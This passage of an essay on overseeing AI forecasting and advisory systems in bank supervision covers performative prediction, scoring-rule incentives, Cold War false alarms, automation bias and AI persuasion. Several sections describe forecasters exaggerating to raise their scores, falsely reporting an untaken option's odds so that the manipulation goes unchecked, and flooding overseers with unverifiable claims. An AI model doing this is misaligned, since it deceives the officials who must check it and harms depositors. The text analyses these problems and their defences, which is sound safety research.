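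A court can examine a single case more thoroughly, and it can order the supervisor to lift a freeze. But somebody has to bring the case, and a depositor whose name appears in a secret answer may never find out. Judges or independent inspectors would therefore have to approve some questions before anyone could ask them. Legislatures can act even earlier, as Gallagher's subcommittee did when it questioned officials about a data centre that did not yet exist. They can decide which questions are lawful and refuse to fund the rest. But they are poorly equipped to judge individual answers, and members who receive secret briefings often cannot tell their voters what they learned.

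These checks work only if the minister cannot appoint the auditors, edit the log or dismiss the judge. They also work less well for questions whose answers have both a good and a bad use. A bank supervisor has good reason to ask which large depositors moved money abroad this month, because such transfers may be the first sign of a run. If some of those depositors also finance the opposition, the minister may learn their names from a proper answer. The log will show only a lawful question from an authorised user, so the auditors will have to look at what happened to the depositors afterwards.

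## Whether a forecast changes what it forecasts

Suppose nobody misuses the central system, and the supervisor asks it how likely a certain bank is to suffer a run this month. The system answers 50%, and a newspaper prints the figure. Some depositors who had been calm withdraw their money, while others who had feared worse leave theirs in. By evening, 50% may no longer be right. Bengio and colleagues believe that an answer can be neutral, meaning that the system gains nothing from the answer's effects. People who count answering as acting doubt this, and their best examples are cases like this, where the answer helps cause the event it is about.

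When a forecast changes what it forecasts, researchers call it performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the name to "performative utterance", a philosophers' term for words that change the world instead of describing it, and credits Perdomo and colleagues with introducing the concept for predictive models. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of stock price predictions that influence traders and therefore the price.

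### Three honest answers to one question

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces the probability p, readers react, and the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This function is a made-up example. A forecast p is a fixed point if it is still accurate after people have heard it, that is, if f(p) = p. This happens at 10%, 60% and 90%, because each makes one of the brackets zero. The AI could announce any of the three and be right, but the bank's customers would much prefer 10%.

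If the AI announces 50%, the true probability becomes 47.6%. Suppose the newspaper prints each new probability as a correction, and readers react to it in the same way. The probability falls to 44.6%, then to 41.0%, and after ten rounds it is about 12% and still approaching 10%. If the AI starts at 70%, the probability rises to 71.8%, 73.8% and 75.9%, and after ten rounds it is about 88% and approaching 90%. An announcement of 60% would be accurate, but 59% would eventually lead to 10%, and 61% to 90%.

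An AI that keeps correcting itself like this is honest and has no preference about the bank, but the number it happens to start with determines whether the bank will probably survive the month. Honesty isn't enough to make a forecaster neutral here, because all three forecasts are honest and something still has to select one.

The separate selection code in Bengio and colleagues' design would presumably select 10%. But *When Predictions Shape Reality* points out that firms whose predictions have this kind of power can steer people towards whatever is most profitable for them. An operator that had bet against the bank, for example, might prefer 90%.

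Always selecting the calmest forecast has a drawback too. According to the R Street Institute's *Do you believe central bank assurances?*, a comment by an American think tank, governments facing a possible crisis have to say that the banking system is safe, however bad things are, because they fear that admitting doubts would start a panic. People therefore learn nothing from their assurances. In the summer of 2008 the US Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, said he had no plans to put money into the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A month later he began a rescue that eventually cost $187 billion. A forecast of 10% comes true only if depositors believe it, and they may stop believing a system known to choose the reassuring answer whenever it can.

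### Why a certain panic scores best

Oesterheld and colleagues examine whether proper scoring rules still reward honesty when the forecast affects the outcome. One of their examples is the quadratic score. If p is the forecast probability that an event will happen, the score is 1 − 2(1 − p)² if it happens and 1 − 2p² if it doesn't, so a fully confident forecast earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

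The paper does not apply this score to its bank run, but doing so takes only a little arithmetic:

| Announced chance of a run | Chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 50% | 47.6% | 0.500 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

An AI built only to maximize its score would forecast that a bank run is certain. That forecast slightly overstates the risk, but announcing it makes a run 94.6% likely at a bank where the chance would have been 10% after a different, honest forecast.

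Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use a formula that helps to explain this. The expected squared error of a forecast is the sum of two parts:

(announced chance − true chance)² + true chance × (1 − true chance)

The first part measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second how unpredictable the event is. A weather forecaster can't change the second part, because a forecast doesn't affect the weather. The newspaper's AI can reduce it by frightening depositors. If it announces 10%, the inaccuracy is zero and the unpredictability is 0.09. If it announces 100%, the inaccuracy rises only to about 0.003, while the unpredictability falls much further, to about 0.051.

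Training only on historical data never rewards a system for influencing events, and Oesterheld and colleagues think a system trained this way may never learn to take its influence into account. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways the problem could still arise. A system might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Competition between companies might favour the systems with the best records. Or a system that learned to predict well from history might try to keep its score high once it is in use and knows that it can affect the outcome. Bengio and colleagues' ban on selecting predictors by their record in use addresses the competition between companies, but only among developers who follow it.

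### How far from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem in the bank-run example can arise even with a less excitable public. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point, even if there is only one fixed point and people's reactions dampen the forecast's influence. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, a forecast strictly between 0% and 100% almost never both maximises the score and is a fixed point.

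An AI can score slightly better by exaggerating even when its forecast has little influence on the outcome. Suppose that raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the chance of a run by only 2, and that the only honest forecast is 80%. Announcing 80% gives an expected quadratic score of 0.680. Announcing 90% raises the true chance to 82% and the expected score to 0.692.

Oesterheld and colleagues also give a limit on the size of the error:

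‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L × ‖g(p)‖ / γ

Here L is the forecast's influence, the most that the true probabilities can change per unit change in the forecast. The best score an honest forecaster can expect depends on how predictable the event is, and g(p) measures how steeply that score changes near p. The curvature, γ, measures how heavily the scoring rule penalizes small inaccuracies. The error can therefore be large if forecasts have a lot of influence, or if the rule rewards predictability more than it penalizes inaccuracy.

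For a yes-or-no question and the quadratic score, the error is at most L times the distance between the forecast and 50%. In the example of the exaggerated forecast, L is 0.2 and the forecast is 40 points from 50%, so the error can be at most 8 points, which is exactly the gap between 90% and 82%.

In simulations of yes-or-no questions, the largest errors reached this limit for any influence up to 0.5. At that level, a forecast can be 25 points away from the probability it produces and almost 50 points away from the only honest forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues then simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The average error was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome by seven points and understating another by seven. These results show that substantial errors are possible, but we can't use them to estimate the errors at a real bank, because all the cases were simple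 and linear and nobody knows the value of L for a country's depositors.

### Repairing the score

Designers can fix most of this for yes-or-no questions. If they know a limit on the forecast's influence, they can base the scoring rule on an exponential function whose slope is small compared with its curvature everywhere. They can then make the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as they like.

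The drawback is that the rule is very lopsided. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. A system trained this way might be careless about banks whose chance of failure is close to 50%. The researchers prove that any rule achieving the same result has this defect, and that the defect grows exponentially as the designers demand more accuracy.

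Even under the repaired rule, if there are several fixed points, the AI would favour either the one with the highest probability or the one with the lowest. In the bank-run example, it would stop announcing that a run is certain, but it would still have a reason to prefer a forecast of 90% to one of 10%, or the other way round.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. They also prove that when the forecast's influence is small, the unavoidable error shrinks no faster than the influence does. Roughly speaking, forecasts about two outcomes lie on a line, and a rule can penalize inaccuracy more and more heavily along it. Forecasts about three outcomes can vary in more than one direction, and no rule can be strict enough in all of them at once.

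If a supervisor asks which of forty banks will fail first, the question has at least forty possible outcomes. She could ask forty yes-or-no questions instead, but a forecast about one bank can still affect the others, because money that leaves one bank usually goes to another. A system scored on all forty answers might score better overall by giving a wrong answer about one bank if that answer made the other thirty-nine more predictable.

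Oesterheld and colleagues think it is more promising to change what the system is optimising. The designers could train it to match the probability that resulted from its last forecast, without rewarding it for moving that probability. Like the newspaper's series of corrections, this process ends at a fixed point under suitable conditions. They show that prediction markets, in which people bet on events, also settle close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight in the market. These methods remove the incentive to exaggerate, but the fixed point the system reaches may still depend on where it started.

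### Asking what would happen under each decision

Sometimes every possible forecast is made wrong by the reaction to it. Suppose a bank is sure to fail without an emergency loan and sure to survive with one, and the supervisor grants the loan whenever the system puts the chance of failure above 50%. A forecast above 50% is wrong because it leads to the loan, and a forecast of 50% or less is wrong because the bank gets no loan and fails. Boeken and colleagues give a similar example, in which forecasts of many Covid-19 cases lead governments to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. If people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast, there must be a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct after people react to it. But officials often act on a threshold, so there may be no such forecast.

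Their remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts. The system would forecast that the bank will fail without the loan and survive with it, and both parts stay correct whatever the official decides. Boeken and colleagues prove that when we know only which things can influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed exactly when the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. Conditioning on the loan blocks the route through the official but not the route through depositors who read in the newspaper that the bank will fail without a loan, so the supervisor would have to keep the forecast secret or make publication part of the condition.

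But conditional forecasts give the system a new way to influence events. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm, which can be restated with a bank. A loan would give the bank a 50% chance of survival, and a forced sale would give it 25%. If the system reports both figures honestly, the official chooses the loan and the system's expected quadratic score is 0.5. If it claims that the loan gives only a 20% chance, she chooses the sale, and the system's honest 25% forecast for the sale raises its expected score to 0.625. Because she doesn't grant the loan, nobody finds out that the 20% figure was false.

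This is close to what Wiener feared from the clever slave. It requires only a score that makes a sale easier to predict than a loan, so the system doesn't need a will of its own. An audit that compared the system's forecasts with what happened would miss the problem, because the only forecast anyone could check was accurate.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general, and suggest two ways around it. The supervisor could reward the system according to how good the result is by her own standards. She would have to write those standards down, and the system would then have the kind of stake in the outcome that Bengio and colleagues want to avoid. Alternatively, she could estimate how unpredictable the result was and correct the score for it, so that the system gains nothing from easy cases. This requires at least two observed results for each action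 taken, which is possible for a lender with thousands of similar loans but not for a supervisor with one failing bank.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson proposes asking two or more systems for conditional forecasts and giving each a joint score, which is its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. The joint scores therefore always add up to zero. If one system's forecast leads the official to choose an easily predictable option, that option is also easier for the others to predict, so the advantage cancels out.

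The official believes the most favourable forecast she receives for each option and chooses the option that looks best. Suppose one system falsely forecasts a 20% chance of survival with the loan, while its rival gives an honest forecast of 50%. She grants the loan. The false forecast has an expected quadratic score of 0.32 and the honest one 0.50. Subtracting the rival's score from each system's own gives the first system −0.18 and the second +0.18. If both gave the same false forecast, she would choose the sale and both could expect zero, but either could gain 0.18 by switching to an honest forecast.

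Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning that no system could do better by changing only its own forecasts, the official chooses the option she would prefer if she knew the truth, and the forecasts about that option are honest. He also proves that among scoring rules that treat all options, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get this protection by accident.

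The guarantee is weaker for options the official rejects. If she grants the loan, the systems gain nothing by giving a deliberately false forecast of the sale, but they also lose nothing if that forecast is somewhat wrong. To get reliable forecasts of both options, she can occasionally choose at random between options she finds acceptable. Hudson's version lets her exclude disastrous options, whereas an earlier method by Chen and colleagues required some chance of taking every option.

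The proofs assume that every system knows the true probabilities. This conflicts with Drexler's advice to give systems different training and knowledge so that they cannot collude. The assumption is even less realistic in intelligence work, where one system may have read a secret report that the other has not. The official may then believe a forecast that is more hopeful only because the system that made it does not know about the report. She could average the two forecasts instead, and Hudson proves that this also works with two systems if her preferences about risk are consistent in a standard sense. But that proof still requires both systems to know the true probabilities.

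Hudson tested joint scoring in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. He deliberately trained the forecasting models so that they could benefit from influencing which action was chosen. Models scored individually became very accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions as a whole, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With joint scoring, accuracy improved for all actions and the decisions kept getting better.

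In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Making two different predictions from the same model compete removed more of this behaviour, and removed it faster, than ending the reward for it. This is encouraging, but the models were small and had no secret reports. Hudson says the next steps are tests with real data and proofs for forecasters who have different information.

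Joint scoring also rewards the systems only for giving the official honest forecasts. If she publishes those forecasts, the public, including depositors, may still react in a way that none of the conditions covered.

### What depositors do with official news

Depositors react to official information about their banks. Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, studied the Great Depression, when partial lists of banks that had secretly borrowed from the lender of last resort unexpectedly became public. Depositors withdrew more from the listed banks than from those left off. Anbil concludes that an emergency lender that never reveals its borrowers would reduce the stigma of borrowing. An earlier version, *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), adds that the stigma faded for banks named early once others had been named, so the effect of an announcement may depend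 on what follows it.

A penalty can have a similar effect. In 2013 India's regulator imposed unusually large penalties on a few commercial banks, presumably to make banking safer. Chicago Booth Review's *Are Big Bank Penalties Good or Bad for the Financial System?* (2024) reports that the penalties reduced depositors' confidence and led them to withdraw money, and connects this result to low trust in institutions.

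The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 shows how little time there may be to correct a mistake. On 8 March the bank's parent company announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise capital. The next day, customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, almost a quarter of all deposits, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's inspector general. Requests for another $100 billion followed on 10 March, and the state regulator closed the bank. The newspaper's AI would hardly have had time for ten corrections.

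A Federal Reserve review lists several apparent triggers of the run. One was the possibility that credit rating agencies would take negative action, so people may have reacted to a judgment they only expected. Others included changing sentiment about the technology sector and a close network of investors and companies who withdrew their money together, encouraged by social media.

The collapse was not only a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the bank had large unrealised losses on its securities and more than 94% of its deposits were uninsured. The inspector general blames management both for taking these risks and for communicating the plan badly. A forecaster who had warned in February that the bank would fail might have hastened the failure, but would not have created these weaknesses.

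None of these cases involved a published probability that a bank would fail. Anbil's lists and the Indian penalties are good evidence that depositors act on official information about particular banks, and Silicon Valley Bank is good evidence that they can act within a day. These cases don't provide a value for L. A forecast from a system that had also read the intelligence reports might affect depositors much more than a list of borrowers would, or much less if they had learned to distrust the system.

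### Questions that an answer leaves alone

Many questions that banks and intelligence services ask do not have this problem. If a bank asks where a missing payment went last Tuesday, the system's answer cannot change where it went. Nor can an answer change whether two accounts belong to one person or whether a calculation is correct. Some questions about the future are also free of the problem, because nobody who hears the answer can influence the event, such as whether it will rain heavily on election day.

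The answers to other questions have almost no effect on what they forecast because they come too late. Boeken and colleagues mention researchers who limited their Covid-19 forecasts to short periods, in which new government measures would have little effect on the numbers. A bank can likewise ask how much money will arrive in the next ten minutes from payments already on their way. A forecast for the whole day would not be safe in the same way, because customers can withdraw their money within a day, as many of Silicon Valley Bank's did.

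Keeping a forecast secret makes more questions safe to ask, as long as the few people who see the answer do not act on it before the event. The counterfactual oracle is the extreme case, because it is rewarded only for forecasts that nobody reads. But forecasts are of little use to an official who never acts on them. So for questions about bank runs and failures, she will usually have to accept that the forecast has some influence on the outcome, and ask for a forecast under each decision she is considering.

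## Whether the people who receive the answers check them

The official at the financial supervisor can ask for a forecast of what would happen under each decision she is considering. If she then signs whatever the system recommends, she has no control over the system. Supervised advice is a form of control only if she can tell when an answer is wrong and is willing to reject it. Intelligence services and armed forces faced this problem decades ago with much simpler computers.

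### The KGB's monthly score

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet Union's main security and intelligence service, built a computer model to warn of a surprise nuclear attack by the United States. The model was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board for the White House, describes the model. The US government partly declassified the review in 2015. The review relies on intelligence reports and often uses the word "reportedly".

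VRYAN went into use in 1979. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The database held 40,000 items, each with its own weight. The American reviewers never saw the list of items, but they had heard that it covered the military, political and economic factors the Soviets considered decisive in the Second World War.

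The model measured Soviet power against the combined power of the United States, which was set at 100. Its experts believed that the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike at 60, but preferred 70. Below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

Reports based on the model went to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, once a month. A partly censored passage of the review mentions a Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. But the reviewers found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, and they say its influence on the Politburo is unclear. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study, says that the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate used a computer program to prepare an assessment in early 1981.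 Nobody has shown, however, that Soviet leaders followed the computer's results.

Even so, the leaders would have found it very hard to check the score. A Politburo member could ask whether a budget figure was correct, but he had no way to tell whether 45 was the right total for 40,000 weighted items. The KGB had also told the Politburo that it could not assess the balance of power without such a model, so the leaders had little to compare the score with. The Advisory Board suspected that they found a computer model especially credible because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

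The score may have been roughly right. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed to achieve their military objectives. But the KGB's analysts also assumed that the United States might attack if it became decisively stronger. Even an accurate measure of Soviet weakness could not show whether the Americans wanted a war.

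People can also fail to check a conclusion that didn't come from a computer. In 1984 two American intelligence estimates firmly stated that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Advisory Board found that the analysts had explained away facts that didn't fit. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, concluded that the Soviet talk of war expressed real fear and also served as propaganda.

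### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack, as did screens at the headquarters of the American bomber force and the Pentagon's command centre. A simulated attack had somehow entered the live warning system.

Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, explained what happened next in a report attached to William Odom's memorandum *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at the bomber headquarters and the Pentagon noticed something was wrong, because they also received data directly from the warning sensors. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles. The officers dismissed the attack as false in less than six minutes. Fighters and the president's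 airborne command post took off, but no nuclear-armed aircraft did.

More false alarms followed the next summer. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive briefing, explains that NORAD's computer routinely sent messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally 000. On 3 June 1980 some of the zeros turned into twos, apparently because of a faulty 46-cent chip. The bomber force received reports of 2 missiles and then 200, and its crews started their engines. The satellites and radars again showed nothing unusual, yet the command posts took about half an hour to end the alert. The same fault set off another alert three days later.

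In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported first one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that he thought the warning was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he reasoned that the Americans would begin a war with a barrage rather than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite technology. Ground radar, which would have detected real missiles a few minutes later, showed nothing. Retaliation was not Petrov's decision, and several levels of command above him could also have recognised the mistake.

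In all three years, people could compare the warning with evidence that had not passed through the faulty system. Several headquarters saw the same attack on their screens in 1979, but their agreement did not make it any more likely to be real, because the screens all depended on NORAD's computer. The same problem arises with the central system. If three banks and a ministry all tell the official that a bank is failing, they may all be repeating the system's answer. To check it, she would need the bank's payment records from the bank itself.

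She could do this within minutes for the claim that large depositors are leaving. But if she isn't cleared to read the intelligence report that points to a foreign government, she could check the claim about that government little better than the Politburo could check its score of 45.

People further from the sensors have even less to go on. In a memoir quoted in the briefing, former CIA director Robert Gates describes how Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The briefing places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. Brzezinski had no radar at home, so he depended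 on officers elsewhere to check the warning. A minister would depend in the same way on the official who sends the recommendation.

Brown told Carter that there would probably be more false alarms, but that human safeguards left no chance of an irreversible mistake. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who studied the incidents, thought this too optimistic, because officers might have been jumpier and launched bombers if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* likewise attributes some of the scepticism in 1979 to low tension between the United States and the Soviet Union. A bank supervisor is most likely to need the central system's warnings during a crisis, when a false one will seem most plausible.

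### How people respond to advice in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when available evidence shows it to be wrong. It can also lead people to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. An automated aid made an error, and the established practice was to rely on the automatic settings.

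People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it. An official who often disagrees with the central system may therefore be no better at checking it than one who always agrees.

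Horowitz and Kahn tested how advice affects a simple military decision. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was right.

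People changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI are especially likely to overestimate it.

But some of the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, people correctly identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five, which is hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. So the experiment is better evidence of how easily advice influences people than of how well they check it.

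In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or under and had attended university. The paper's tables show that 14% of the cadets' answers changed, against 23% for the comparison group, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often.

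The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed 8.5% of their answers when told it was extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. For the public, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. They suggest that military training may be the reason, but say they cannot prove it.

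But the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, so they had better reason to stick with their first answer. The description of the adviser was also unrelated to whether its advice was right, so the cadets were trusting the researchers' word. Similarly, an official who trusts the central system because its operator calls it well tested is relying on the operator's word.

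A system's accuracy can make people less careful. Lyell and Coiera reported in a 2016 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

### Fewer errors and less checking

In an invented example, the supervisor's reviewers read every answer the central system gives. The first version is wrong 10% of the time, and the reviewers, who see mistakes every day, catch 80% of them. A later version is wrong 1% of the time, but the reviewers have come to trust it and catch only 20% of its mistakes.

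| Per 1,000 answers | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong answers that reviewers catch | 80 | 2 |
| Wrong answers that get through | 20 (2%) | 8 (0.8%) |

The later version is better for the banks, because fewer than half as many mistakes reach them, but the reviewers contribute much less. If each answer takes half an hour to review, they spend about six hours on every mistake they catch in the first version and 250 hours on every mistake they catch in the later one. If they also wrongly reject 1% of the later version's correct answers, they block about five correct answers for every mistake they catch, so the reviews may even do harm. Given these figures, a manager could reasonably propose ending them.

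Suppose a corrupted data feed pushes the system's error rate back up to 10% while the reviewers still catch only 20% of mistakes. Now 80 wrong answers in every 1,000 get through, four times as many as with the first version. But the reviewers would reject about 20 wrong answers instead of the usual two, so a supervisor who keeps count might notice the change and stop using the system until she finds the cause.

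She also needs to know which mistakes get through, because eight slightly inaccurate ratings may do less harm than one wrong freeze.

In practice, she would not know how many mistakes the reviewers miss. She could estimate this by secretly mixing in some answers she knows are wrong and counting how many they reject. This might also keep them more alert, because they would see mistakes more often.

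### More claims than anyone can check

In the aircraft experiments, people only had to accept or reject a short recommendation. A language model can also argue for its answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations.

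In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change with the effect of a non-political chat. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm raised it by 6.9 points, and the AI by 5.9 points more than that.

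The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The AI normally replied almost at once with nearly 300 words. When the researchers made it write like a person, taking about a minute and a half to write about 50 words, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of people and AI systems, those that made more checkable claims were generally more persuasive.

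The participants were poor at judging whether these claims were true. Whether they thought a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (correlation 0.05). Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. In a typical 14-minute conversation, a participant given 37 claims would have about 23 seconds to check each one, even if they spent no time reading or replying.

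In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The AI's effect on people's political views mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months. This fading would do little to protect a bank if the AI persuaded an official to freeze its transfers, because the official would only have to stay persuaded until she signed the order.

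The results do not apply directly to the official. The researchers told their AI to persuade, while the central system's designers could tell theirs to inform. The participants were members of the public who were paid to give opinions in online surveys, not to find mistakes. The official also knows more about banks than most participants knew about the policies, but knowledge gave participants only limited protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

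These experiments suggest that influencing one reader may take much less ability than deliberately steering several institutions, which might require more than any human adviser has. This is because the AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can say in a short time. Even a system that isn't trying to persuade anyone might have this effect if its designers reward it for thorough answers. A ten-page case for freezing a bank could persuade the official simply because she cannot check it all before the deadline.

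### What makes it easier to disagree

The best-supported remedy is to give officials evidence that does not come through the system. Such evidence allowed officers to dismiss the false missile alarms, and the remedy is also consistent with research on automation bias. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs encourage people to question a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

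The supervisor may therefore gain more from keeping a few analysts who can read a bank's accounts than from asking the system for longer explanations. She could have them write down their own view before they see the system's answer. Participants in both aircraft experiments did this, but neither experiment tested whether it helped them spot bad advice.

More time should also help, but the evidence is indirect. Hackenburg and colleagues slowed and shortened the AI's replies in the same test, so the effect of each change is unknown. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds gave them both less time and worse pictures.

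During a bank run, extra time to check may only lead to criticism that comes too late, as Wiener warned. The official might do better to ask the system for the three facts that matter most to its recommendation and spend her half hour checking those. She could still be misled if the system omitted an important fact.

After studying the failures of 1984, the Advisory Board recommended that analysts set out several possible explanations for questions of grave importance, instead of one firm conclusion. They would estimate how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow if leaders wrongly rejected it.

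In the bank case, the system might give an 80% chance that ordinary fear is driving the withdrawals and a 20% chance that a foreign government is behind them. The official would probably act on the first explanation, but she might also warn other banks, because ignoring a real attack could do so much damage. If the system had answered only "ordinary fear", she would have had no reason to warn them.

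This advice is sensible, but the board based it on past mistakes and did not test it. The aircraft experiments give reason to expect mixed results, because the cadets responded to information about the adviser's reliability while the young members of the public hardly did. The advice also depends on honest estimates, which the official may be unable to check.

Finally, the person who receives an answer must be free to refuse to act on it. Petrov reported that the alarm was false, although the computer had classified it as an attack. In November 1983, parts of the Soviet forces went on unusual alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise, and the American officers in charge chose not to respond. The Advisory Board thought their decision was right but that they had made it by instinct, because nobody had given them guidance on what such an alert might mean. These cases show that letting people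 refuse to act on a warning can be valuable. They don't show how often people would refuse correctly, and none of the experiments tested what happens when someone could lose her job for refusing.

The official's willingness to refuse may also depend on whether the procedure calls for a signature or a veto. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame others less for harm caused by inaction than for the same harm caused by action. If a freeze needs her signature, she can avoid blame by waiting, but if it takes effect unless she vetoes it, the safest choice for her career may be to let it through.

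## Whether an adviser is kept an adviser

An official who checks every answer and feels free to refuse it can still lose control if her institution stops requiring her signature. Karnofsky proposed software that shows people their options and carries out none of them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen replied that such software will tend to be replaced by agents, software that acts, because agents are faster and cheaper and learn more.

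### Faster, cheaper and better informed

Waiting for a person limits how fast a system can work, and Branwen uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to calculate the limit. If one step takes a share h of a process's total time, speeding up the other steps can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. In his example, a person overseeing a high-frequency trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, so improving the program can at most double the speed of decisions unless somebody removes the person.

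Suppose the central system takes five hours to analyse a bank and the official takes half an hour to decide. Removing her would shorten the wait by 9%. If a later version finishes the analysis in one minute, removing her would shorten the wait by 97%. Her superiors would then have a much stronger reason to do without her, even though she works as fast as before.

Her checks may also become less useful. Branwen describes this in advanced chess, where people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the program suggest moves and picked among them. From about 2007, he writes, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Chess players could see this because they had thousands of games with clear results. Bank failures are rare, so a supervisor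 could remove her officials without knowing whether they were catching more mistakes than they made.

Branwen's second reason depends on a broad idea of agency. He counts a program as acting when it chooses which part of a text to examine again, how long to work on a problem, which examples to learn from or what new data to request. These choices can save a lot of work. Suppose the system has to find what share of its deposits a bank can lose in a week before it runs out of cash, to within a tenth of a percentage point, and it can test cases in a simulator. It would need something like a thousand cases if it picked them at random, but only about ten if it started in the middle and kept halving the remaining range.

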